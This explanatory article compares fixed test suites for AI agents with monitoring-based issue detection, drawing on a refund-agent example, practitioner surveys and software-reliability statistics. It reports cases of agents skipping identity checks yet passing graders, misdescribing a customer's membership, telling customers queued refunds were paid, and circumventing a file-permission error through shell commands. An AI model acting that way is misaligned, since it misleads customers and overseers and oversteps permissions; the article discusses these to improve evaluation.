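# Fixed test suites for AI agents and the turn to anomaly and issue detection

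## What is a fixed test suite, and what does issue detection do differently?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a database query or a payment function, and uses what they return to choose its next step. Before developers release an agent, or a new version of one, they commonly run it on a prepared set of tasks and grade the results against written criteria. A set that they reuse for each version is a fixed test suite. In issue detection, developers instead record what the agent does in simulated or live use, look for unusual behaviour, and then work out whether it was a fault. Some practitioners argue that detection is replacing fixed suites, a contested claim that companies selling monitoring software have helped to promote.

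### The parts of a test

Companies use different terms for the parts of an evaluation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides a convenient set of definitions. A task is a single test case with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at a task is a trial. Developers usually run several trials per task because a language model's output varies from run to run. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. The trace, or transcript, is the full record of one run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may end a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

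The word "harness" has two uses. An evaluation harness runs the tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades. An agent harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and subagents, which are other agents that the first one starts to handle part of the task. "Harness" alone normally means the agent harness. A test score depends on both the model and the harness, so changing either can change the score.

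Graders can be code, language models or people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern. A language model can grade tone or clarity, but its grades vary and must be checked against human judgement before use. Expert reviewers set the standard for both, but they are too slow and expensive to grade everything.

When a team runs several trials per task, it also has to decide which success rate to use. If an agent succeeds with probability p and its trials are independent, the probability of at least one success in k trials, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The probability that all k trials succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. At p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k may be enough for a programmer who needs only one good solution out of three. But a shop's customers each get one conversation, which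 is why Anthropic recommends pass^k where users expect consistent behaviour.

Tests also differ in purpose. A capability test measures what an agent can do, and its pass rate should start low so that the team has something to improve. A regression test checks that the agent can still do what it could do before, including anything the team has fixed. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop means that a recent change probably broke something. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task into the regression suite. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

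### One test for a refund agent

Take a customer-support agent for an online shop. It can look up an order (`lookup_order`), verify a customer's identity (`verify_identity`), issue a refund (`issue_refund`), send email (`send_email`), and call a research subagent that reads, for instance, a courier's published rules. One test for it might look like this:

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back |
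| Starting state | The courier delivered the order six days ago; the database holds no refund for it |
| Policy in the agent's instructions | Refund up to $100 within 30 days of delivery; verify identity before any refund |
| First grader (code) | The database holds exactly one refund for this order, of $60 |
| Second grader (code) | The support ticket has the status "resolved" |
| Third grader (language model) | The closing message states the amount and when the money will arrive |
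| Trials | Five, each starting from a clean copy of the database |

A correct run calls `lookup_order`, `verify_identity`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, in that order. Suppose that in one trial the agent skips `verify_identity`. The customer in the test is genuine, so the refund is still correct. The ticket closes and the message is clear, so the run passes all three graders. In live use, the same agent would issue a refund to anyone who could quote the order number. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, an engineering guide that uses nearly the same example, treats checks on the final answer alone as smoke tests, good for catching total breakage and little else.

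The obvious fix is to add a fourth grader that looks for the identity check in the trace, but deciding how strict to make it takes some thought. If the grader only requires `verify_identity` to appear somewhere, an agent that refunds first and verifies afterwards will pass. If it expects lookup, verification and refund, and gives partial credit for expected tools in the right order, the faulty run still scores two thirds, which is enough to pass if the pass mark is lenient. A grader that compares only tool names would also accept a call that verifies the wrong customer, because it doesn't check the arguments.

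Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took wherever they can, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee. Even the expected result can be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. But the identity check is a rule in its own right, because the shop doesn't want the agent to refund an unverified person. It doesn't matter to the shop whether the agent reads the courier's rules before or after it opens the order. The refund example in Anthropic's guide lists an identity check among the required tool calls.

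Two groups measured how often agents breach procedure in runs that pass. They used τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, benchmarks in which an agent serves simulated customers and is graded largely on the final state of a database. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) had a language model extract rules from the agent's instructions and check traces against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one rule. Many breaches were trivial, and the most common one across that model's traces was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But OpenAI's o4-mini went ahead with account changes without authenticating the customer 7 times across its 140 traces, which include both passing and failing runs.

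*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run like this, which reaches the right end state by breaking procedure, a "corrupt success". Between 27% and 78% of the successes it examined were corrupt, depending on the model and on whether the agent was serving an airline or a shop. In one airline case, a customer falsely claimed Gold membership. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human with a note describing her as a Gold member. The run got full marks because the grader required only that the agent look her up and leave the database unchanged.

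The percentages need some caution. Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for any violation, however slight, and they used a language model as the judge, although the researchers reread all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 124. Most of the models in both papers also have newer versions now. But a grader that inspects only the final state will miss any fault that leaves that state correct, whichever model is tested.

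### From an anomaly to an issue

Somebody had to think of the missing identity check before anyone could write a grader for it. Detection does not depend on that foresight.

Suppose the refund agent has been live for some months and the shop keeps its traces. The team uses them to compute signals, which are measurements such as the tool error rate, the cost per conversation or the share of customers who sound frustrated. One Tuesday the share of frustrated customers climbs from 4% to 7%, while the tool error rate stays flat. An engineer reads the affected conversations and notices that most come from people who paid by gift card and are now writing in for the second time. In their earlier traces, `issue_refund` returned the status "queued", but the agent told them that the shop had paid the money. The payment provider had begun holding gift-card refunds for manual approval on Monday. The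 engineer records that since Monday the agent has told 212 customers that their queued refunds were paid.

This is a silent failure, meaning it raises no error, so every automatic check still reports success. The kettle test would have kept passing because the test environment's copy of the payment system still behaved as it did before Monday.

Gollapalli, Hylak and Koticha (2026), in *Everything You Need To Know About Agent Observability*, report real cases of this kind. In their account, a slight rise in frustration led to a group of similar conversations and then to a failing database provider, after which the monitoring software automatically created an issue. The three speakers work for Raindrop, which sells that software. They give no figures on how often the procedure finds a real fault or misses one, so the talk shows only that the sequence can work.

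An anomaly is a trace, or a change in a signal, that departs from what is normal for the system. It may be harmless. For example, user frustration also rises when couriers go on strike. An issue is a recurring fault with a definition, a start date and a count of affected users. In software operations, an incident usually means an event serious enough to need an immediate response. The gift-card fault was an anomaly on Tuesday morning and became an issue once the engineer had described it. It would become an incident if the shop had to stop all refunds and call in staff. Most issues never become incidents, and some incidents begin when an angry customer calls, before anyone has looked at a signal.

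Detection can also begin with reading traces. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation, recommend in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* that an expert read at least 30 and write free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. The expert then groups the notes into named types of failure and keeps reading, to 100 traces or more, until new traces show no new types. They advise against writing a detailed list of criteria first, because reviewers focused on checking each item can miss problems outside the list.

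### Known and unknown failures, before and after release

It is tempting to think of suites as the work before release and detection as the work after it. In practice a team can look for known or unknown failures at either stage:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Run the kettle test on the new version and require the identity check | Count yesterday's refunds that had no identity check before them |
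| Unknown failures | Let simulated customers talk to the agent and read the traces without fixed criteria | Follow up a rise in frustration among real customers |

A known failure in live use can also justify a guardrail, a check that runs inside the request and can stop an action. The shop could refuse every call to `issue_refund` until `verify_identity` has succeeded. Guardrails have to be fast and right nearly every time, since a false alarm blocks a genuine customer. Checks that run after the conversation can be slower and can use a language model as judge.

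Findings can move from one cell to another. Once the engineer has defined the gift-card issue, it is a known failure, and the team can add a task in which `issue_refund` returns "queued" and the agent must not claim that the shop has paid. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* recommends that such tests run the current agent on the old input. Replaying the old trace would only confirm that the old agent failed. Husain and Shankar describe the same loop on hamel.dev, where regression tests check for known faults before each release, and monitoring finds new ones and estimates how often they occur.

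Tests before release harm no users and can run on every change, as Anthropic notes, but they create false confidence if they do not resemble real use. Monitoring after release records real use, but it finds a problem only after it has reached someone.

### The word "eval"

People in the field use "eval" (short for evaluation) for almost everything in the table above, which causes some of their disagreements. Anthropic's guide defines an eval as a test that gives an AI an input and applies grading logic to the output, and it concentrates on automated tests without real users. hamel.dev uses the word for both public benchmarks that compare models and checks on a particular product, which may include human review and experiments on live users. *Walking around the app* (2025), from the practitioner's newsletter Normcore Tech, refers to testing both before release and on live outputs. It treats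 a daily live test as the minimum and pre-release tests as a luxury for teams with the capacity.

Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* lists six meanings of "evals", including a fixed input whose output a person reviews, a benchmark that current models are not expected to pass, and a grader running on a sample of live traffic. The post responds to a claim by the chief executive of Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, that evals are the future. It argues that evals are not enough. Hardly anyone disputes this if "evals" means a fixed list of tasks, and Anthropic also tells teams to combine such lists with monitoring and human review. But the term can also mean any systematic grading of what an agent does, which would include the monitoring Raindrop sells, and the post concedes that this monitoring is technically a kind of online eval. It also acknowledges that its author has an incentive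 to favour monitoring.

### The precedent in ordinary software

Ordinary software went through a comparable change. Raindrop recalls that when companies shipped programs on CD-ROM, a bug could take years to fix, so they tested heavily before release. Web software, which runs on the maker's own server, removed most of that delay. In *The Other Road Ahead* (2001), Graham drew on the online-shop software he and Robert Morris began building in 1995 to argue that letting users find the bugs was a good plan for web software. Gradual releases contain fewer bugs, and a developer who can reproduce an error can release the fix at once. Many teams have since kept tests for the critical parts of a program and relied on error monitoring for much of the rest. Agents differ from ordinary software in ways that limit the comparison. A hotel-booking site offers its users predefined choices, as O'Reilly's *Evals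 Are Not All You Need* points out, and when it breaks, engineers get an error report showing exactly what went wrong. An agent that skips an identity check or misreads "queued" produces no such report, and quickly correcting its instructions does not recover a refund already paid to the wrong person.

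## Has the use of fixed suites really declined?

The claim that agent developers are giving up fixed suites in favour of monitoring comes largely from Raindrop, whose co-founder and chief technology officer, Ben Hylak, has argued for monitoring in a blog post and a conference talk. Raindrop sells monitoring and Braintrust sells evaluation tools, so both have a commercial interest in the answer. The available surveys are small or come from another vendor, and none shows a fall in the use of fixed suites.

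### The argument for a decline

According to Raindrop, suites fall behind because teams add a test each time they find a failure, so over time the suite becomes "a collection of issues you already know about". If the shop's refund agent passes 95 of 100 such tests, 95 old faults have not returned. The shop still doesn't know how often customers get a bad answer, because the 100 cases are not a random sample of customers' requests. Raindrop accepts that suites are good at catching old faults and recommends running about 100 cases as a smoke test, then releasing the change to a small share of users and watching for anomalies, complaints and failed tasks.

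The post also quotes a founding engineer of Replit, which makes a coding agent. Users can ask such an agent for almost anything, so the engineer expects any test set to lag behind real requests. A team could break an important feature without knowing that it exists. The engineer recommends A/B testing, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of real users and compares the results. The engineer calls A/B tests "also critical" and still advises engineers to keep their test set up to date, so the quote supports adding live experiments to a test suite rather than replacing it.

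Much published advice tells developers to assemble a set of, say, 1,000 examples. Hylak (2026) said in his talk *Designing Agents* that "nobody's doing that", then softened it to very few people. He also described a team that moves its agent to a new harness and finds 80% of its tests useless, because they require calls to particular tools. The 80% is hypothetical, and the problem affects some tests much more than others. A test that requires the refund agent to call `lookup_order` would break if the new harness found orders in another way, but one that requires the database to hold one $60 refund would still work. Later in the talk, Hylak still advised developers to keep their tests as code and run them on the whole agent.

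Raindrop reports that most of its customers who also use Braintrust have found their evals less useful than they expected. These customers chose to pay for monitoring as well, so they are probably less satisfied with their tests than the average team. Vendors' claims also need caution in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that the websites of monitoring tools for generative AI often report use in production without any formal evaluation of whether the tools work.

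### The argument for testing first

The Braintrust post that Raindrop was answering, *A/B testing can't keep up with AI* (Li and Goyal, 2025), is about A/B tests and doesn't argue against monitoring. Goyal is Braintrust's chief executive. Li and Goyal argue that companies could try only a few versions of a sign-up page when each took a lot of design and engineering work, but AI can now produce twenty, and automatic graders can score them all without waiting for users. They therefore advise teams to use evals wherever they can and keep A/B tests for cases such as measuring how users react to a slower model.

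Raindrop accepts that versions will multiply but draws the opposite conclusion. If a product adapts to each of a million users, each adaptation can introduce new faults, and nobody can write tests for all of them. The two companies differ mainly on whether a team can say in advance what a good result is. The team can do that for the $60 refund, and a grader could check any number of versions before a customer sees one. If an agent adjusts its tone and level of detail to each person, the team may not know what the grader should check until people start using the product.

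They also disagree about how long an A/B test takes. Li and Goyal write of waiting weeks for results, while Raindrop says that answers arrive in hours. Anthropic gives days or weeks. The wait depends heavily on traffic, as the refund agent can illustrate. Suppose a new version raises the share of frustrated customers from 4% to 5%, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of conversations needed with each version:

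n ≈ 7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

A shop with 500 conversations a day, split evenly between the two versions, would need almost four weeks. A product with a million conversations a day would need less than a day, even if it gave each version only 1% of its traffic. Hylak himself advises against experiments for products with five or ten users. The teams behind such products have to rely more on tests and on reading traces.

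Anthropic sells models and agents rather than evaluation software, and its guide favours building a suite early. It describes teams without one as stuck in "reactive loops", where they wait for a complaint, reproduce the fault by hand, fix it and hope nothing else has broken. The guide recommends eval-driven development, which means writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it, then working until the agent passes. Anthropic and Raindrop also disagree about how a suite affects the move to a new model. Raindrop expects a team with a suite to lose time adapting its old tests. Anthropic says such a team can upgrade in days, while competitors without tests face weeks of checking. Neither company gives figures, and the answer probably depends on whether the tests check results or particular tool calls.

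Anthropic did not follow this advice with its own coding agent, Claude Code. It began by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and then for over-engineering. The team behind Bolt, another coding agent, also built its evals after the product was in wide use. The guide uses these cases to illustrate how teams come to need a suite as they grow, but they also show that a product can get quite far without one. The guide recommends combining a suite with other methods, six in all, including A/B tests, so that one can catch what another misses.

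Husain and Shankar recommend reading traces before writing tests. On hamel.dev, they answer "Generally no" to the question of whether teams should practise eval-driven development. They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways for a team to guess which ones will matter, so teams should write tests for errors that someone has observed. They make an exception for definite rules, such as never mentioning a competitor. In their own projects, they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, and they expect most of that effort to go into understanding failures rather than building automated checks. They would also retire an expensive test that always passes, unless it guards against a serious failure, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information.

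### What the two sides share

Their practical advice is more similar than the dispute suggests. Husain and Shankar say that a useful test set often grows to 100 or more cases, close to Raindrop's 100 or Anthropic's starting 20 to 50. Raindrop runs evals on its own product because it constantly changes its detectors and would otherwise break them for customers. Many of its customers also use Braintrust or a similar tool, LangSmith. Braintrust's *The Eval Manifesto* says that teams need evals, observability (the ability to see what an agent is doing in use), and a tight feedback loop between the two. They still disagree about when to write tests and how much a release should depend on them.

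Practitioners' opinions of evals have changed more than this advice has. *The Return of the Eval*, a 2026 newsletter post, says that people called evals essential in 2024, then declared them dead, and have since come back to them. Unlike Raindrop, it attributes the backlash to teams spending weeks labelling examples by hand, only for a better model to make the failures disappear. The author builds evals for clients and was writing after a conference run by Arize, which sells evaluation and monitoring tools, so the post is weak evidence about the wider industry. It also counts traces, token use and scheduled grading as evals, so part of the return it describes is to monitoring.

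### What the surveys counted

Three groups have asked developers about their practices. LangChain, which sells LangSmith, ran two large surveys, *State of AI Agents* (2024) and *State of Agent Engineering*. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines interviews with an online survey. *AlphaEval* (2026), which builds a benchmark from companies' real tasks, includes a survey of companies with AI products.

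| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, 2024 | Over 1,300 professionals | Offline evaluation 39.8%; online evaluation 32.5% |
| LangChain, November–December 2025 | 1,340 professionals | Offline evaluation on test sets 52.4%; online evaluation 37.3%; no evaluation 29.5% |
| Pan and colleagues, interviews, 2025 | 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use | No benchmark set 75% |
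| Pan and colleagues, online survey, July–October 2025 | 31 practitioners with agents in production or pilot use | Human review 74%; language model as judge 52%; rules 42% |
| *AlphaEval*, 2026 | 27 AI product companies | No explicit evaluation criteria 25.9%; testing left to developers as a side task 70.4% |

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed (75%) worked without a benchmark, which Pan and colleagues defined as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, close to a fixed suite. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. This looks like the best evidence for a decline, but Pan and colleagues do not describe the teams as having abandoned a suite. They explain why suites were hard to build. In regulated fields there was little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team customised its agent so much for each client that a standard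 set was not feasible. Seven of the 20 teams were relying on expert review while they built test sets for their own tasks, so some teams were moving towards suites.

People also did much of the checking that a suite might do. In one case, an agent recommended repairs to a computer system and engineers carried them out. In the online survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A team can manage without a suite more easily when an expert sees each result before anyone acts on it, but this is harder to keep up when an agent works alone for hours.

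The interview sample is also small, and the researchers didn't choose it at random. They began with companies in their own professional network and expanded from there. Even with a random sample of 20 teams, the true share of teams without a benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The researchers caution against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

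The online survey cannot show whether the use of fixed suites has declined, because it had no question about them. It drew 306 responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use, and only 31 of those answered the question on evaluation. Respondents selected which methods "currently integrated into your system" gave them confidence in the quality of its output. The choices included expert review, a language model as judge and rules for a particular field, but not a set of test tasks. A team that ran a large suite before every release might have ticked only "expert review".

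LangChain's later survey did cover test sets, and a little over half of respondents said they ran them. Online evaluation, which grades live traffic, was less common, although it rose to 44.8% among respondents with agents in production. About 89% reported some form of observability, but this only means that a team can see what its agent did, and a team can store every trace without looking for faults in them. The figures for online evaluation are a better guide to how many teams assess live behaviour, and they are lower than the figure for test sets.

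The two LangChain surveys also come closest to measuring change over time. Between them, the share of respondents running offline evaluation rose by 12.6 percentage points, and the share running online evaluation rose by 4.8. With around 1,300 people in each survey, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. The samples were broadly similar, with about half the respondents at companies of fewer than 100 people and some 60% in technology. But they were not the same people, and the 2024 edition discusses testing among the controls that companies place on agents, so respondents may have understood the question differently. None of these surveys repeats an identical question to a comparable sample. No measurement therefore shows a decline in the use of fixed suites, and the one rough comparison available suggests an increase.

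### Use and trust

A team can keep running a suite while losing confidence in what it shows. In the *AlphaEval* survey, 17 of 27 companies (63%) had low confidence that model updates improved their products. The survey gives no earlier figure, so it doesn't show whether confidence has fallen. The companies' doubts may also come from having poor tests rather than from disappointment with good ones, since seven had no explicit criteria for a good result and 19 left testing to developers as a side task.

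The music service Spotify uses evals together with controlled experiments on users. Its *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* calls evals "opinions, not evidence" unless a team has checked them against what happens in live use. One way to check is to take past changes that the team both scored offline and tested on users, and count how often the suite preferred the version that worked better for users. If it did so only about half the time, the suite is no better than chance at choosing between versions.

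Spotify gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company whose coding tests showed no improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 even though the model had become much better at longer tasks. According to Anthropic, Qodo responded by building a new set of evals for those tasks. Because Qodo replaced a suite it no longer trusted with another one, a survey of suite use would show no change.

Hylak asked his audience whether they would delay moving to a new model by two weeks to update their evals, and he guessed that most would not. A team that wouldn't wait may still run its suite on every change, but it doesn't let the suite hold up a release. The question would therefore help to separate whether teams use a suite from whether they trust it, but none of the surveys included it.

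## Why can an agent's failures not be listed in advance?

To write a complete fixed suite, a team would have to know every way its agent could fail. The limits of sampling are a good reason to doubt that this is possible, as is the difficulty of deciding beforehand what counts as a failure. People often cite a weaker reason, the number of paths an agent can take. Gollapalli and colleagues, who sell monitoring, argue that every extra tool, memory source or subagent adds to the possible runs, so no set of examples can cover them all. They are right about the numbers, but developers of ordinary software face huge numbers too and have found ways to manage them.

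### Counting the paths

Suppose an agent has 8 tools and makes 10 tool calls in a run. It has 8 choices at each step, so there are 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences. At one run per second, trying each sequence once would take 34 years.

If the main agent can also start a subagent that has 5 tools of its own and makes 4 calls each time, the subagent can go through its part of the task in 5^4 = 625 ways. Each step of the main agent then has 8 + 625 = 633 options, because it can call one of its 8 tools or start the subagent. Over 10 steps that makes 633^10 sequences, or about 10^28, which is about 10^19 times as many as without the subagent.

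Even this count leaves out most of what varies in a real run. A $60 refund and a $6,000 refund count as the same call. The count also excludes what the tools return, although an agent should act differently after reading "queued" than after reading "paid".

However, a team doesn't need a separate test for each path. The shop's rule, for example, is that an agent must check identity before issuing a refund. If `verify_identity` and `issue_refund` are two of the 8 tools, 6^10 (about 60 million) of the 1.07 billion sequences contain neither call. In half of the rest, a refund comes before any verification, so about 507 million sequences break the rule. A single grader that checks the order of those two calls would flag all of them. Many of the other differences between paths don't matter.

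Whoever writes that grader has to know the rule, and the grader can judge only the runs that the agent produces. But the number of paths alone does not show that nobody could list the failures.

### Covering many combinations with few tests

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) starts from a similar problem. A device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values has 10^20 possible settings. The paper examines how many inputs must have particular values at the same time for a fault to appear. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, that number is two.

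In the software that Kuhn and his colleagues reviewed, no failure needed a combination of more than six conditions. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared the results with earlier studies. One of these studies covered medical device recalls, including 109 with detailed enough records. Testers could have found 97% of the reported flaws by trying every pair of settings, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of documented failures needed only one or two conditions. In *Our Research Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked on this research, gives the same maximum of six for thousands of failure reports.

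This finding is the basis of combinatorial testing. If no fault needs more than four conditions, a test suite only has to include every combination of four input values. The 20-input device has 48,450,000 such combinations, but each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 4,845 of them. A suite that never repeated a combination would need only 10,000 tests. Kuhn and colleagues expect about 20,000 in practice, which is feasible if software generates the tests. The resulting table, with one test per row, is called a covering array.

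A small one for the refund agent might vary three factors with two values each. Trying everything would take eight tests, but these four include every pair of values:

| Test | Payment method | Person writing | Time since delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit card | Genuine customer | 6 days |
| 2 | Credit card | Impostor | 40 days |
| 3 | Gift card | Genuine customer | 40 days |
| 4 | Gift card | Impostor | 6 days |

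This array would miss the gift-card fault, in which the agent told customers that a queued refund had been paid. The fault appears only when a genuine customer asks for a gift-card refund in time, a combination of three values. Under the shop's refund policy, a correct agent would refuse both gift-card requests in the array, one because it is too late and the other because it comes from an impostor. Running all eight combinations would include the missing case, but the agent would still pass unless the tester also thought to make the payment system return "queued".

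Testing all pairs of input values has also missed bugs in practice. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of Remote Agent, software that autonomously planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether it reached a correct plan, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Larger combinations have done better. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST cites several studies in which arrays covering four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though it acknowledges that finding all defects is not guaranteed.

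### What the tester does not control

Much of this also applies to agents. A team can vary the customer, the order and the tool outputs, and a covering array is a sensible way to choose among the combinations. But the method works best when the tester can name and set all the relevant factors, and with an agent the tester can do this for only some of them.

Combinatorial testing is effective only if testers identify the input parameters and their possible values, according to the interviewee in *Conversations*, published in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. The interviewee adds that the finding about six parameters came from looking back at known faults. A web form has a fixed number of fields, but a customer can write anything to an agent. Testers usually handle large ranges of input by dividing them into classes and assuming that software that handles one member of a class correctly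 will handle the others. This assumption is risky for language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) notes that seemingly minor changes to a prompt's wording or structure can affect the result.

The tester also sets only the starting conditions and the environment, and the agent chooses its own path. A fault may depend on something the agent did at step 3, such as leaving the delivery date out of a summary, and the tester has no setting for that. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. They had real-time systems in mind, but the warning applies to agents too.

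Gollapalli and colleagues made a coding agent's file-writing tool return a permission error. The agent worked around the error by creating the file with a tool that runs shell commands. This workaround would be helpful if the error were a glitch, but a breach if somebody had deliberately denied permission.

An agent can also take different paths from the same starting point. Suppose one row of a covering array triggers a fault in 5% of runs. A single run will usually miss it, and the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Running all 20,000 rows 59 times would take about 1.2 million runs. So even when a team tests the right combinations, clean runs show only a sample of what the agent might do with them.

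### What a clean suite proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the usual 95% confidence level, a statistician solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which dates to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is well known in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who have performed an operation n times without a particular complication.

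After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 0.3%. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 runs without a failure.

The true rate may be far lower, since 3/n is an upper bound rather than a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. A team that sees no failures in ten suites therefore shouldn't treat the sum of the ten bounds as its expected failure rate.

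The rule can also give too low a bound. A team might get its 1,000 runs by running 100 tasks ten times each. Ten trials of the kettle task provide good evidence about broken kettles but hardly any about gift cards. If the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task, the team has closer to 100 independent observations, and the bound is nearer 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) states that test cases for safety-critical software must be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in operation. It adds that, at the time, nobody could use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. Even a suite drawn from real conversations, rather than from old bugs, will become less representative as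 users' requests change.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a program which has run for a time t₀ without failing will last for a further time t. If nothing else is known about the program, this chance is t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t = t₀. By the same reasoning, an agent that has passed 1,000 representative runs has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000.

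An observer may have grounds for more confidence, such as a long record with a very similar product, but most of that confidence then comes from what the observer already believed, not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the required median time to failure is a thousand times longer than the time available for testing, so the observer would essentially have to believe the claim before the test began.

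Finding and fixing faults improves reliability, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system, where total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear early, which leaves the rare ones. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking, a team that changes its agent's model or instructions has to start counting clean runs again.

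For the most demanding applications, testing would take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10^-9. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. They assumed that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and noted that the problem is harder if it doesn't.

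A refund agent doesn't have to be nearly that reliable, and a team can simulate many conversations at once. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes much easier when a system rarely receives inputs and each test is quick. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target is over a million years for a system with ten inputs per second, but 16 days for one with an input per month. A team may well be able to run thirty thousand simulated conversations, so it can support a modest claim about its agent by testing alone, provided the simulation is realistic.

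That proviso has grown more important as computing has become cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the testers can fully trust the test harness and the oracle, which decides whether a result is correct and, for an agent, is the grader. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

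### Estimating the kinds of failure still unseen

A team that knows its agent's failure rate still doesn't know how many different faults lie behind it. Suppose it has collected 200 failures and sorted them by kind, and 30 of the kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of failures observed:

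30 / 200 = 15%

Of the 200 failures, 30 are each the only example of their kind, so each of those 30 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The next failure therefore has roughly a 30 in 200 chance, or 15%, of being a new kind.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed this method from ecology and applied it to software testing. Ecologists who have caught a sample of insects want to know how many species they missed. Böhme used a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs for another program to find crashes. He treated each input as an animal and each path through the tested program as a species, with crashing paths as separate species.

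In one experiment, a fuzzer tested a library that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. The fuzzer had not found a crash, but a first crash would also count as a new path, so the same figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this as a way to assess the risk that remains when testing has exposed no errors.

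Estimating how many kinds remain is harder. One common formula adds f₁² / 2f₂ to the number of kinds already found, where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. With Böhme's figures, this formula gives a total of roughly 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was probably about 1,000 too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. Estimation is difficult partly because this fuzzer uses what it has already found to choose new inputs, which biases its sample. The estimates also apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

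An agent team faces similar difficulties. The 15% in the example is a share of failures, so if 2% of conversations fail, about 3 in 1,000 conversations will bring a new kind of failure. The 15% also depends on how finely the team sorts failures. If it treats a wrong delivery date as a separate fault for each courier, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The 200 failures include only those somebody noticed, so the gift-card customers' failures would be missing if nobody had read their conversations.

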